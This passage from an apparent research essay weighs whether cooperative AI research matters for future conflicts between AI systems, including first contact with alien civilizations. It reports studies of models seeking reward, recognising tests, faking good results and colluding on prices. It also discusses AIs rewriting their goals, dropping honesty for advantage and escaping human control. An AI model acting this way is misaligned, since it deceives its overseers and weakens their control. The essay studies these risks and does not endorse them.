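Varied training may also have the less welcome effect of encouraging reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a habit raises the score by 50% in one kind of task, while a general strategy raises it by 10% in every kind. If the model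 trains only on that kind of task, the habit has the advantage. If it divides its training equally among ten kinds, the habit raises the average score by only 5%, so the general strategy does better. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough.

This complicates efforts to give AI a cooperative disposition that carries over to new situations. The obvious method is to train an AI to cooperate in many different settings, but it might learn to cooperate only when it expects a reward.

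The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

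### Role or disposition?

Payne's models were playing characters, and their instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Gemini 3 Flash, playing that leader, called its reputation for unpredictability a tool. A model that plays a reckless leader on request may be portraying the character well rather than showing its own tendency to take risks. But the role doesn't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played the same leader and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

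A stable disposition should show up across roles and tasks, and there is some evidence of this. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them. Later models from the same companies behaved in similar ways in the nuclear crises. But the situation seems to matter at least as much as the model. GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint when it faced a deadline, and putting Mythos Preview in a team made a large difference on one task and hardly any on another.

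Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that late in one training run, a model often reasoned at length about what a test rewarded. It could recognise a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that the testers wanted it to follow every instruction. Models that agree to a truce in an experiment might likewise be guessing that the experimenters want one.

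Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that models learn threats and blackmail from human writing, which is full of ultimatums and unequal treaties. On this view, training a model to be helpful makes this behaviour less common, but it returns under pressure. The essay contains no experiments, though GPT-5.2's response to deadlines fits the argument. Mythos 5's truces suggest that behaviour under pressure can improve a great deal from one model to another. Anthropic didn't isolate the cause, so developers can't simply copy it.

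The mechanisms in these experiments are more likely than the success rates to apply to very different future systems. The Price equation holds for anything that selection shapes, and a single turf war proves that agents can sabotage each other without hostile goals. But a truce rate of 98% is almost no evidence of how often civilizations would make peace. The agents in the turf war were copies of one model, shared a language and could ask a human to step in.

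Games between different companies' models are a little more like a meeting of strangers, and in Payne's games the players often misread each other. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control rather than a strategy. Claude and Gemini interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness, shortly before it escalated and beat them. Yet all three models were trained on human writing, which two alien civilizations would not have in common.

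## Could dispositions given to AI now last until such a meeting?

A disposition meant for first contact would have to last until the meeting, which Hanson and colleagues estimate is 200 million to 2 billion years away. An AI trained today only has to keep its dispositions until its developers replace it, often within a year. Before first contact, AI systems may redesign themselves or build successors many times, and the disposition could be lost each time.

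The table gives the probability that a disposition survives, assuming that once lost it never comes back.

| Chance of losing it at each redesign | Survives 1,000 redesigns | Survives 1 million redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | Practically zero |
| One in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10% the first time, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |

A disposition will eventually be lost if every redesign carries the same small risk of losing it, but it can survive a large risk that shrinks quickly. In the last row, nearly all of the loss comes from the first five redesigns. If the real risk behaves like that, the early redesigns matter far more than the billion years that follow.

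A civilization may also redesign its AI fewer times than the timescale suggests. If technology has a limit, a civilization that reaches it has little left to improve. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the standard assumption that a capable AI would keep improving itself. An AI that can't tell whether a smarter successor would share its goals has much the same reason to hesitate before building one as people have now.

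### How could values last a billion years?

An AI normally has a reason to keep its goals. If it wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead, it will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces this argument back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro, and notes that it rests on assumptions that some learning systems violate. For instance, a "model-free" agent learns which actions bring reward without predicting their consequences, so it never judges a change of goals this way.

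An AI that wants to keep its goals may still fail to do so. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties "tile", meaning roughly that an agent with the property will build successors that also have it. The results so far are basic and concern idealized agents that maximize expected utility. They don't establish whether a trained neural network would pass on its dislike of war.

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a regime could make its values last, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the method. A government would write a constitution, train an AI to uphold it and give that AI the power to enforce it. It would store copies of the AI in many places. As the working versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution.

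Copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose a civilization keeps 21 copies of its original AI, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption per century, and repairs them every century by majority vote. The chance that most of them are corrupted in the same century at any point in a billion years is about 3 in 10 billion. Each settlement could carry its own set, so light lag wouldn't prevent the checks. Interpretation is a bigger problem, because the original AI would have to make decisions about alien neighbours that its makers may never have considered.

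A regime wouldn't need all of this from the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure themselves for another 20, then 40, and so on. Twenty-seven periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than a billion years. If each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of all 27 succeeding would be 76%.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that only a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI could impose stable values everywhere, and he doubts that this will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from other expanding civilizations in about a billion years, so its values might not last forever. But a bargaining disposition only has to last until that competition begins.

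Hanson's doubt about a takeover is more serious, though Forethought argues that lock-in doesn't require a single ruler. Where defence has the advantage, the first settlers' values could last as long as they hold their star systems. But durable institutions could preserve fanaticism as well as a good approach to bargaining, and they would preserve the good approach only if somebody had included it.

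### Won't the successors work it out?

By the time of contact, AI systems may have studied bargaining for hundreds of millions of years, so anything people could teach them now would look primitive. They would also have a strong reason to learn how to avoid war if doing so served their goals.

Researchers who work on the problem accept much of this objection. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, but worries that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, could remove the option by mistake.

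An AI may be able to bind its successors before it is wise enough to choose the right commitments. For example, an early AI might design probes that can never give up a galaxy they have settled, because it expects this to deter attackers. A later AI may understand that two civilizations with this rule will fight over any galaxy they both reach. But if the rule is built into every settlement, and every settlement resists attempts to change it, the later AI will be unable to remove it.

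General ability also doesn't guarantee careful thought about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. DiGiovanni's impression, which is not based on measurement, is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have since published initial tests of how willing models are to make commitments.

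An AI's decision procedure may also fail to correct itself. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses whatever action will cause the best results. Suppose a neighbour inspects such an AI and will leave a galaxy alone only if it predicts that the AI will too. Once the inspection is over, the AI's choice can't affect the prediction, so the AI will take the galaxy. The neighbour foresees this, so both lose the deal.

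An AI that expects such inspections would do better to rewrite itself beforehand. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that causal decision theory recommends this only for future dilemmas, and that in dilemmas already under way the agent should carry on as before. The rewritten AI would therefore keep deals based on inspections made after the change and break those based on earlier ones. More intelligence wouldn't remove this difference, because it isn't a mistake by the AI's own standard, and some philosophers agree that it isn't one.

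Reflection can likewise lead to different places from different starting points. Forethought gives the example of someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. The two standards of fairness discussed earlier, which gave A either 67% or 62% of a frontier, are a less extreme case that could matter for bargaining. If no further fact about the world settles which standard is right, two civilizations could think about fairness for a million years and each keep the standard it began with.

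Spite is the clearest case of a flaw that intelligence wouldn't fix, because a smarter but equally spiteful successor would just be better at hurting its rival. In the frontier example, the spiteful A rejects any share below 55, so it would fight rather than accept an even split, and it would reject any redesign that made it accept one.

Spite is durable but not permanent, because a spiteful AI might give it up for a better offer. The AI prefers a 60–40 split to war, so it would gain by removing its spite if that were the only obstacle to the deal.

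People may not have to solve bargaining theory themselves, because if the first very capable AIs are aligned with human wishes, they can do much of the research. If they are misaligned, people may never get a chance to hand it over. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) sets out conditions that must hold for present technical work to be useful. The case for working now on advice against hasty commitments is stronger than for most other research, because such advice is worthless to an AI that has already made them.

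### A backup plan for misaligned AI

Finnveden's proposal for that second case appears in Forethought's *Project Ideas*, published in 2024 and updated in 2025. Researchers would study how training data, training methods and prompts shape the "personalities" of AI systems, and look for traits that are easy to influence. Developers could then favour traits that would lead to better dealings with other powerful agents, in case an AI escapes human control.

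The plan depends on some traits being simpler than alignment. Human values are complicated, and Finnveden thinks no training method would produce them without a highly targeted search. Corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people, might also be unnatural and hard to instil. But an absence of spite, or some wish for humans to get what they want, could be a fairly common result of ordinary training.

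If a trait is common, developers can select for it. If a third of training runs produced a model without spite, a developer who trained ten models under different conditions would have a 98% chance of getting at least one. If only one run in a million produced a model with human values, ten runs would have a 0.001% chance. Finnveden suggests training several models and deploying whichever does best in tests, but calls this a hail-mary effort, partly because a model with information about what the testers wanted could fake good results.

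Developers could instead use fine-tuning, showing a model many disputes and rewarding it for behaving well. But the trait has to work in situations where people no longer control the AI, and developers can't easily create those for training. Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to an existing model, so it may produce a shallow fix that covers only the kinds of case developers can test. Finnveden thinks a trait that results from a different architecture or different pre-training data is somewhat more likely to carry over. The experiments on present systems test whether a trait transfers to another task or prompt, which is a far smaller change than a meeting between civilizations from different galaxies.

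Finnveden thinks fine-tuning could still help, and recommends measuring when its effects carry over. One experiment would compare models trained only on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with models that also played cooperative ones. Another would give a language model a surrogate goal and test whether it tried to keep that goal while modifying itself or designing a future system. The second experiment is more relevant to first contact, because a trait that survived deployment but not redesign would be useless there.

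### When bargaining rewards a change of goals

The paperclip argument for keeping one's goals has an exception that applies especially to contact with equals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI may rewrite its goals because others will then treat it better. The change has to serve the AI's old goals, which usually requires that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of the change. An AI that dominated its home planet would have little reason to make such a change, but it might gain one when it met a neighbour of comparable power.

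In one example, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An AI that made itself hate any share below 80% could probably get $80 from a flexible partner, but if both agents had done this, they would get nothing. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail. An AI that wanted to make paperclips and expected enemies could make itself hate green ones, so that its enemies would attack it by making green paperclips, which its original goal favored.

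Even a disposition to be honest might not last. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, but only raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the AI never lies, the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. The honest AI then loses 50 on average, while an AI that others know can lie loses only 20, because the attacker can't tell whether its castle is strong. A frontier settlement with hidden weaknesses might have the same reason to drop the honesty that its makers had carefully instilled.

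Repeated changes to an AI's goals could lead it to accept an outcome that is terrible by its original goal. Suppose that a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each now values both products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, demands that they adopt its goals. War would leave them with 40 units of each product, while joining it would produce 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, which averages the two counts, joining is worth 75 and war is worth 40, so they join. Under the paperclip maker's original goal, joining is worth nothing and war would have been worth 40.

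Miller and colleagues suggest a safeguard that lets the AI change its goals only if the change is also an improvement by the standards of all its earlier goals. Human-aligned AI could have a similar rule that always tests changes against its makers' values. But the rule mustn't make it easy to cancel the alliance later, or the AI's partners will stop trusting it.

The safeguard protects what an AI wants much more than how it bargains. If a visible taste for revenge would win more galaxies, the safeguard would allow an AI to add one, and an AI that merely lacked spite would have no objection. An AI that cared about its neighbours would count the harm to them as a loss, so it would need a much larger gain before it agreed. Positive concern for others is therefore likely to last longer than a simple absence of hostility, though it also gives others more ways to threaten the AI.

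An AI's early conduct might matter to neighbours even if the AI later changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI which expects to meet equals might treat life on Earth well, partly because of what this would reveal about its goals. They also think an AI spread over many light years would find it hard to hide its goals. This gives even a misaligned AI some reason for restraint, provided that neighbours could find reliable evidence of what happened on Earth.

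### Competition and drift

An AI might lose a disposition it never chose to give up, if rivals without it do better. Miller and colleagues describe a hyper-competitive environment in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. There, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs can't agree to limit the competition. The survivors would use nearly all of their goals to influence one another, and might end up with almost the same goals.

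They might equally end up as a mixture. In the earlier example of firm and flexible demands, the two approaches do equally well when two thirds of opponents are firm. If selection favoured whichever approach did better, the mix would settle there, and 44% of meetings would end in war.

Contact between galaxies probably would not be so competitive. Where defence has the advantage, a civilization that bargains a little too gently loses some territory at the frontier but survives. Selection also needs many rounds, and a civilization with a dozen neighbours has only a dozen first meetings. The danger is greater early on, when companies or states on one planet could replace their AI negotiators every few months and keep those that won the most. The negotiators that were kept might then write the instructions for the first probes.

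Expansion also favors the fastest settlers. Those who average 80% of light speed get 10 million light years further in a billion years than those who average 79%. Frontier settlements will therefore descend from the branches that moved fastest, including any that abandoned slow precautions such as checking each new AI against the original. That would make their AIs unusually likely to have drifted from their original dispositions.

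The border also contains many settlements, and one might be enough to start a fight. If each of 1,000 settlements has a 99.9% chance of keeping a disposition, the chance that they all keep it is only 37%. The other settlements could restrain a violent minority if they were close enough, so a civilization would want its settlements to have rules for restraining each other as well as for dealing with strangers.

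### Which dispositions would last longest?

These pressures affect some dispositions much more than others. The table lists four kinds, from most to least durable. A terminal preference is something an agent wants for its own sake.

| Disposition | Example | Why it might last | What might end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal preference | Concern about suffering, or spite | The AI judges every redesign by it | A neighbour that rewards a change, or faulty copying |
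| Commitment already made | Never giving up a settled galaxy | The AI has made it hard to undo | A loophole, or a successor able to dismantle it |
| Decision procedure | Causal decision theory | It looks correct by its own standard | A rewrite to get better deals in future |
| Learned habit | Offering a truce early | It still works | A tactic that works better |

The order is a judgement, and the middle two could easily change places. A commitment built into every probe might outlast the preferences of the AI that made it, but a mere promise might last no longer than a habit. Preferences come first because an AI usually wants to keep them, but may look for a way out of a commitment it regrets. Habits come last because they are only a means to something else. If an AI offers truces because this worked in training, it will stop when it finds something that works better.

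Skills such as estimating a rival's strength, checking its source code or finding a settlement don't have to last until the meeting. They are useful to an AI with almost any goals, so a successor that lacked them would have a reason to develop them, and probably hundreds of millions of years to do it. A spiteful successor would have no comparable reason to become less spiteful. Human help is therefore most needed in shaping preferences, though nobody yet knows how to reliably instil a preference in an AI that is otherwise misaligned.

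An AI's skills matter more at the start than later. An AI that doesn't yet understand why rigid demands on both sides lead to war might build such a demand into its first probes, and its more skilled successors couldn't call those probes back.

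## Does the prospect of cosmic conflict make cooperative AI research more urgent?

Cooperative AI research aims to make AI systems better at finding and keeping agreements that benefit everyone involved. A border dispute hundreds of millions of years from now makes this research more urgent only if work done soon would change how the dispute goes. Multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps gives a rough idea of the value of that work.

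### A rough calculation

The product has six factors. Earth's AI has to expand, and it has to meet a civilization of comparable power. The two have to come into costly conflict, which has to destroy some share of the future's value. Work done now has to reduce that loss. Finally, the effect has to last until the meeting, and it has to be something that later AIs wouldn't have achieved anyway. With openly invented values,

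0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million of the future's value. Lowering the chance of human extinction by 0.0005 percentage points would be worth the same, if extinction meant losing everything.

The table changes one factor at a time. Results are in millionths of the future's value.

| Factor | Invented value | Result with a low value | Result with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
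| Earth's AI expands | 0.5 | 1 (at 0.1) | 9 (at 0.9) |
| It meets a peer | 0.5 | 1.5 (at 0.15) | 10 (at 1) |
| They come into conflict | 0.1 | 0.5 (at 0.01) | 25 (at 0.5) |
| Share of value lost | 0.2 | 0.025 (at 0.001) | 25 (at 1) |
| Reduction from work done now | 0.1 | 0.5 (at 0.01) | 15 (at 0.3) |
| Effect lasts and wouldn't have come anyway | 0.01 | 0.05 (at 0.0001) | 50 (at 0.1) |

The values for meeting a peer come from Cook's middle case, where the chance of having neighbours is about 15% under SSA and nearly 100% under SIA. The low value for the share lost fits a border war that damages only a thin layer of each civilization. The high value fits someone who weighs suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness and expects threateners to spend 1% of all resources on causing suffering.

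The share lost and the last factor affect the result most, since each can change it a thousandfold, while the existence of neighbours changes it only about sevenfold. Someone who became certain of meeting aliens would therefore have less reason to change priorities than someone who became convinced that a disposition instilled now could last.

The factors also depend on each other. SIA makes neighbours nearly certain, but in the earlier example it cut humanity's chance of expanding to 2%. With those two values, the product is 0.4 in a million, less than a tenth of the original figure.

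Uncertainty about the last factor, however, raises the estimate. Someone who finds 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 equally plausible should use their average, about 0.037, which raises the product to 18 in a million. Most of that comes from the most optimistic guess, 0.1.

### Whose losses count?

The calculation counts a loss to Earth's AI as a loss to us, which is right only if the AI is human-aligned. If the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, the figure drops from 5 in a million to 2.5 in a million.

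The neighbour's losses may count too, if its values overlap with ours. If it loses as much as Earth's side does, and we give its losses a tenth of the weight of our own, that adds 0.5 in a million, for a total of 3 in a million.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is a more speculative reason to care about aliens. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". It draws on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, even if the action doesn't cause that outcome. If the universe is large enough, it contains distant agents who reason much as we do. We can't contact them, but our choice is evidence of what they choose.

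Suppose that building AI to treat its neighbours well loses us 1 unit of value and gains the neighbours 5. Somewhere far away, a civilization faces the same choice about neighbours who share our values. If our choosing to treat our neighbours well is evidence that makes us 30 percentage points more confident that the distant civilization does the same, our expected gain is 1.5 units, which exceeds our loss. The break-even point is 20 percentage points. Under causal decision theory, the distant civilization is irrelevant to our choice because nothing we do affects it.

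In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden estimates that ECL could make it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to get misaligned AI to treat alien civilizations better. In the example, a multiplier of that size could arise if Earth's AI is misaligned. Only the neighbour's losses would then count, so raising their weight from a tenth to a half would make preventing them five times as valuable.

The argument applies only to people who care about what happens in places they can never reach. It also depends on our choices being decent evidence about the choices of aliens, whose minds may be quite unlike ours. Finnveden is more doubtful that ECL gives us a reason to care about the values of distant misaligned AIs, because our choices are probably weaker evidence about theirs.

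Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a stronger reason to help get later decisions right than to act on alien values today. Finnveden notes that future actors will know far more about which values exist elsewhere and will decide what to do with the galaxies.

### Would other civilizations use what Earth leaves?

Cooperative AI research competes for money and people with work to prevent human extinction. Other civilizations may make preventing extinction less valuable, because if Earth's civilization dies out, they may settle the galaxies it would have taken. Maxime Riché (2025) tries to estimate how much they would recover in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*.

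Riché's best guess, based on Cook's simulations, is that other civilizations would recover 84% of the resources we leave. A conservative estimate, based on figures Finnveden published in 2019, is 64%. Both assume a weak form of evidential decision theory, which takes into account that any exact copies of us will choose as we do. Our choices therefore matter more in crowded universes, which contain more copies of us and where another civilization usually takes what we leave. If we don't count the copies, the recovered share is at most 50% on Cook's figures and at most 1% on Finnveden's.

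How those civilizations would use the resources matters just as much. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, Riché guesses that they would create 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as Earth's civilization would, and uses 90% to be cautious. Combined with the 84%, this means others would replace about 75% of the value lost if Earth's civilization never expanded. Preventing extinction would then be worth a quarter of what people who care about the far future usually suppose.

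Riché's model shows which work gains. Let S be the chance that Earth's civilization expands, a the chance that its AI is aligned if it does, and C the value others would create if it doesn't. An aligned expansion has a value of 1 and a misaligned one a value of 0, so the expected value is

U = S × a + (1 − S) × C

In Riché's optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds half the time. An aligned AI always expands, and a misaligned one expands half the time. The probability that the AI expands (S) is therefore 0.75, and the probability that an expanding AI is aligned (a) is two thirds. The table shows the benefit of shifting each probability by one percentage point, as a percentage of the value of the best future. It ignores how hard each shift would be.

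| Change | Nobody uses what Earth leaves | Others replace 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's civilization is more likely to expand, with no change in how often its AI is aligned | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI is less likely to expand | 0 | 0.5 |
| The AI that expands is more likely to be aligned | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second row is the most striking. A paperclip maker that takes the galaxies deprives any good neighbours who would have used them, but makes no difference if nobody else would have. Riché therefore favours what some researchers call "Plan B", work that assumes alignment fails and tries to limit the damage. One idea in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to the same series, is to give early AI systems an active preference against settling space through training, and to remove it later if people are still in control.

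Plan B competes with the backup plan of making misaligned AI less spiteful. An AI that stays at home has no border with other civilizations to fight over, while an AI without spite still expands but gets along with those it meets. Staying at home would protect more of the neighbours' galaxies, but that preference is probably harder to preserve. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want more resources, and if even one branch of the civilization loses the preference, that branch will expand.

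Riché's formula leaves out conflict. In it, galaxies go to whoever takes them, and a misaligned AI is no worse than neutral. If such an AI also fought or threatened its neighbours, stopping it would be worth more than the 0.5 in the table, and so would making it less dangerous to meet.

### Objections to Riché's argument

The 90% is the weakest number. Riché justifies it partly by arguing that if we can't predict how human ancestry affects what a civilization does, we should expect Earth's to be about average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) had argued in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that other settlers may well be worse than our own descendants. Their reason, quoted in the introduction to Riché's series, is that what we would want on reflection probably depends on human culture and the human brain. An alien civilization might also lack consciousness, in which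 case many people would see little value in anything it built.

Riché replies to the first point that an impartial person shouldn't favour a value merely because humans hold it. This is a moral position, and the result depends heavily on it. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL told us to give the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. Capping the weight at half lowers the recovered value from 75% to 42% on Riché's best guess about resources, and to 32% on the conservative one. Preventing extinction would then keep more than half of its value, as Finnveden also concludes.

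Riché also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Riché answers that uncertainty strengthens the argument, because crowded universes contain so many more of our copies that even a modest chance that we live in one dominates the calculation. Uncertainty between causal and evidential decision theory has the same effect. The argument is a wager on the possibility with the largest numbers, and people who distrust such wagers elsewhere have no special reason to accept it.

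Riché guesses that a smaller correction, for stars that burn out before another civilization arrives, lowers the 84% to about 79%. Another small correction would raise it, because Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years and a different species might evolve here and expand in our place.

Even if Riché is right, the change in priorities could be small. If nearly every AI that escaped human control went on to expand, the main threat to expansion would be ordinary extinction risks, and most AI safety work could continue as before. Riché gives some reasons to think many wouldn't expand. For example, destroying humanity takes less ability than destroying it and surviving afterwards. There would also still be plenty of near-term reason to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

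If extinction loses only a quarter of the future's value, cooperative AI research becomes more attractive compared with preventing pandemics, but not compared with alignment research. Its benefit of 5 in a million is then worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, four times the earlier figure, although the research is no more valuable than before.

### Conflict that needs no aliens

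AI systems on Earth could fight each other within decades. The calculation for them has fewer steps, since nobody has to cross between galaxies. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that several AIs reach comparable power at about the same time, and keep the earlier values for conflict, the share lost and the reduction. The effect has to last only years or decades, so let the last factor be 0.2. Then

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

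or 200 in a million, 40 times the figure for first contact. These values are invented too, but most of the gap comes from the last factor, and it is hard to believe that an effect would survive a billion years of redesign nearly as often as it survived ten. For the two cases to be equal, the last factor for first contact would have to be 0.4.

The prospect of cosmic conflict therefore adds about 2.5% to the value of a project that serves both purposes. That won't change many decisions about whether to do the research, but it could affect which version to do.

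| Research | For conflict on Earth | For first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out when models make rash commitments | Useful straight away | Useful if early AIs could bind their successors |
| Keeping spite out of training | Useful | Useful if the result lasts |
| Surrogate goals that survive redesign | Has to work for a few generations of AI | Has to work for all of them |
| Checking another AI's code and computers | Inspectors can visit, and the designs are familiar | The designs are alien, and answers may take millions of years |
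| Getting misaligned AI to treat aliens well | Hardly relevant | One of the main aims |

The first two rows cover much of what researchers are doing now, and someone who had never thought about aliens would have good reason to support both. Priorities differ in the lower rows. Someone worried about the next twenty years would fund inspection and treaties between AI companies or states, while someone worried about first contact would care more about whether a trait is still there after an AI has designed its own successor.

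They also disagree about whom a misaligned AI should get along with. On Earth the most important other party is humanity, which might still strike a deal with an AI that had escaped control. Forethought lists humans, aliens and other misaligned AIs as parties that such an AI might deal with, and thinks the case for caring about the other AIs' values is the weakest. But a training method that removed spite would probably help with all three.

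### Can it wait?

If contact is at least 200 million years away, there seems to be no hurry to do this research. Later AIs will understand bargaining better and will be able to see whether they have neighbours. If defence has the advantage, they will also have less to fear from a war, though no less to fear from threats.

The last factor in the calculation combines two of these objections. The distance in time lowers the chance that an effect lasts, and the skill of later AIs lowers the chance that nobody would have produced it later. If the first chance is 20% and the second is 5%, the factor is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

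Both numbers are higher for work that keeps an early AI from building a rigid demand into its first probes. Advice from later AIs would come too late, and the work's effect doesn't have to last a billion years, provided that later AIs don't make the same mistake. This is the best argument for starting now, but it applies to a fairly small part of cooperative AI research.

Forethought defends the more general view that some decisions can't wait for wiser AI. According to Forethought's *Our research*, an intelligence explosion would bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, including races to grab resources beyond Earth. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the objection that the effects of anything we do, other than preventing catastrophe, will fade over time. It replies that lock-in could happen this century. Without lock-in, the effects of most dispositions chosen now probably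 would fade.

### Could the work make things worse?

All six factors in the calculation are positive, so changing them only makes the benefit larger or smaller. Backfire can make it negative. Suppose a piece of research helps with probability h and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected benefit is then the original figure multiplied by

2h − 1

At h = 0.6, the 5 in a million falls to 1 in a million. At h = 0.5 it is zero, and below that the research does more harm than good. Estimates of the effect's size are therefore of little use to someone who isn't fairly confident about its direction.

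The most obvious risk of cooperative AI research is that commitment tools make threats more credible as well as promises. Better cooperation between AIs could also harm people, as when AI sellers in an Anthropic simulation agreed on minimum prices.

Knowledge itself may be risky. Finnveden points out that an agent using evidential decision theory can influence only things it hasn't yet learned about, so learning too much too early could weaken its bargaining position. People who believed they were in a commitment race might also make unwise commitments. Finnveden suggests it may be better to keep early AI systems from thinking about such questions until they are more competent. That is hard to reconcile with teaching models about bargaining as soon as possible.

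Training can have unintended side effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists several examples. In one, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In another, training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on tests unrelated to taste. A surrogate goal is also a strange preference. Nobody has shown that it would have the same effect, but developers would want to check before giving one to a powerful AI.

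Safe Pareto improvements avoid some of these problems because, if they work as intended, they leave an AI's demands unchanged. But DiGiovanni warns that promoting them could have large side effects. The research agenda therefore looks for clear-cut failures, such as a model making a high-stakes commitment without using its available time and tools to look for alternatives, rather than trying to change how models bargain in general. For AI companies, it proposes only steps that take little effort and preserve the option of using safe Pareto improvements later.

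A more basic response is to set aside effects whose direction we can't judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) develops two ways of doing this. One is to leave out everyone for whom we have no idea which option is better, and decide by the effects on the rest. According to the paper, this favours helping people in the near term over shaping the far future. Here, it would leave the case for preventing AI conflict on Earth largely intact but remove most of the case based on first contact.

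### Settling early or dispersing instead

A civilization could prepare for neighbours by rushing to claim territory before they arrive, but a head start of 1,000 years would add only a few millionths to its territory, about as much as the cooperative research gains in the calculation. With the invented numbers, a civilization that expands should expect to lose 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% of the future's value to conflict. If rushing made that loss even a thousandth larger, because the probes left before anyone had checked how their AI bargains, the added loss would outweigh the gain. Some of the extra territory would also come from neighbours who might have used it just as well.

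Dispersal protects against attack but not against threats to create suffering elsewhere, and it may not be worth the resources. If it permanently took up 10% of a civilization's output, it would use ten times the 1% it was meant to save. Dispersing only near the border could make sense, and so could dispersing everywhere if conflict were much more likely than the calculation assumes.

Nobody has to decide about dispersal this century, and the later AIs that do decide will know far more about weapons and neighbouring civilizations. The timing of the first launches is more urgent, and on balance it is better to wait, provided that nobody else on Earth launches first.

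### What the organizations are working on

The organizations closest to the subject mostly justify their work by the risk of conflict between AI systems in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk states in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it aims to reduce s-risks by addressing the worst outcomes of advanced AI, mainly through research on conflict and cooperation between powerful AIs. This research covers conflict at first contact, but its justification doesn't depend on first contact happening.

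The Center on Long-Term Risk has two main programmes. One studies "personas", the characters that language models take on, because a malicious one could pose especially serious s-risks. The center says that by mid-2026 it had decided to concentrate on malevolent ones. The other programme studies safe Pareto improvements. Its researchers are testing models for rash commitments, working on the theory and building a benchmark of how well models reason about the subject. They expect to hand some of the open questions to AI assistants.

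Very few people do this second kind of work. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, the center's notice for a training course it planned for August 2026, puts the total at the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time workers. In a field this small, one more capable researcher could make a noticeable difference, which is a reason to expect good value from additional work regardless of one's views about aliens.

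Forethought comes closest to citing first contact directly, since its list of project ideas includes aliens among the parties an AI might have to deal with. However, its *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million for more immediate priorities, namely work on AI-enabled coups and new areas such as digital rights and space governance. Space governance could matter for first contact because rules about who may launch probes, and with what AI on board, would shape the civilization that eventually makes contact.

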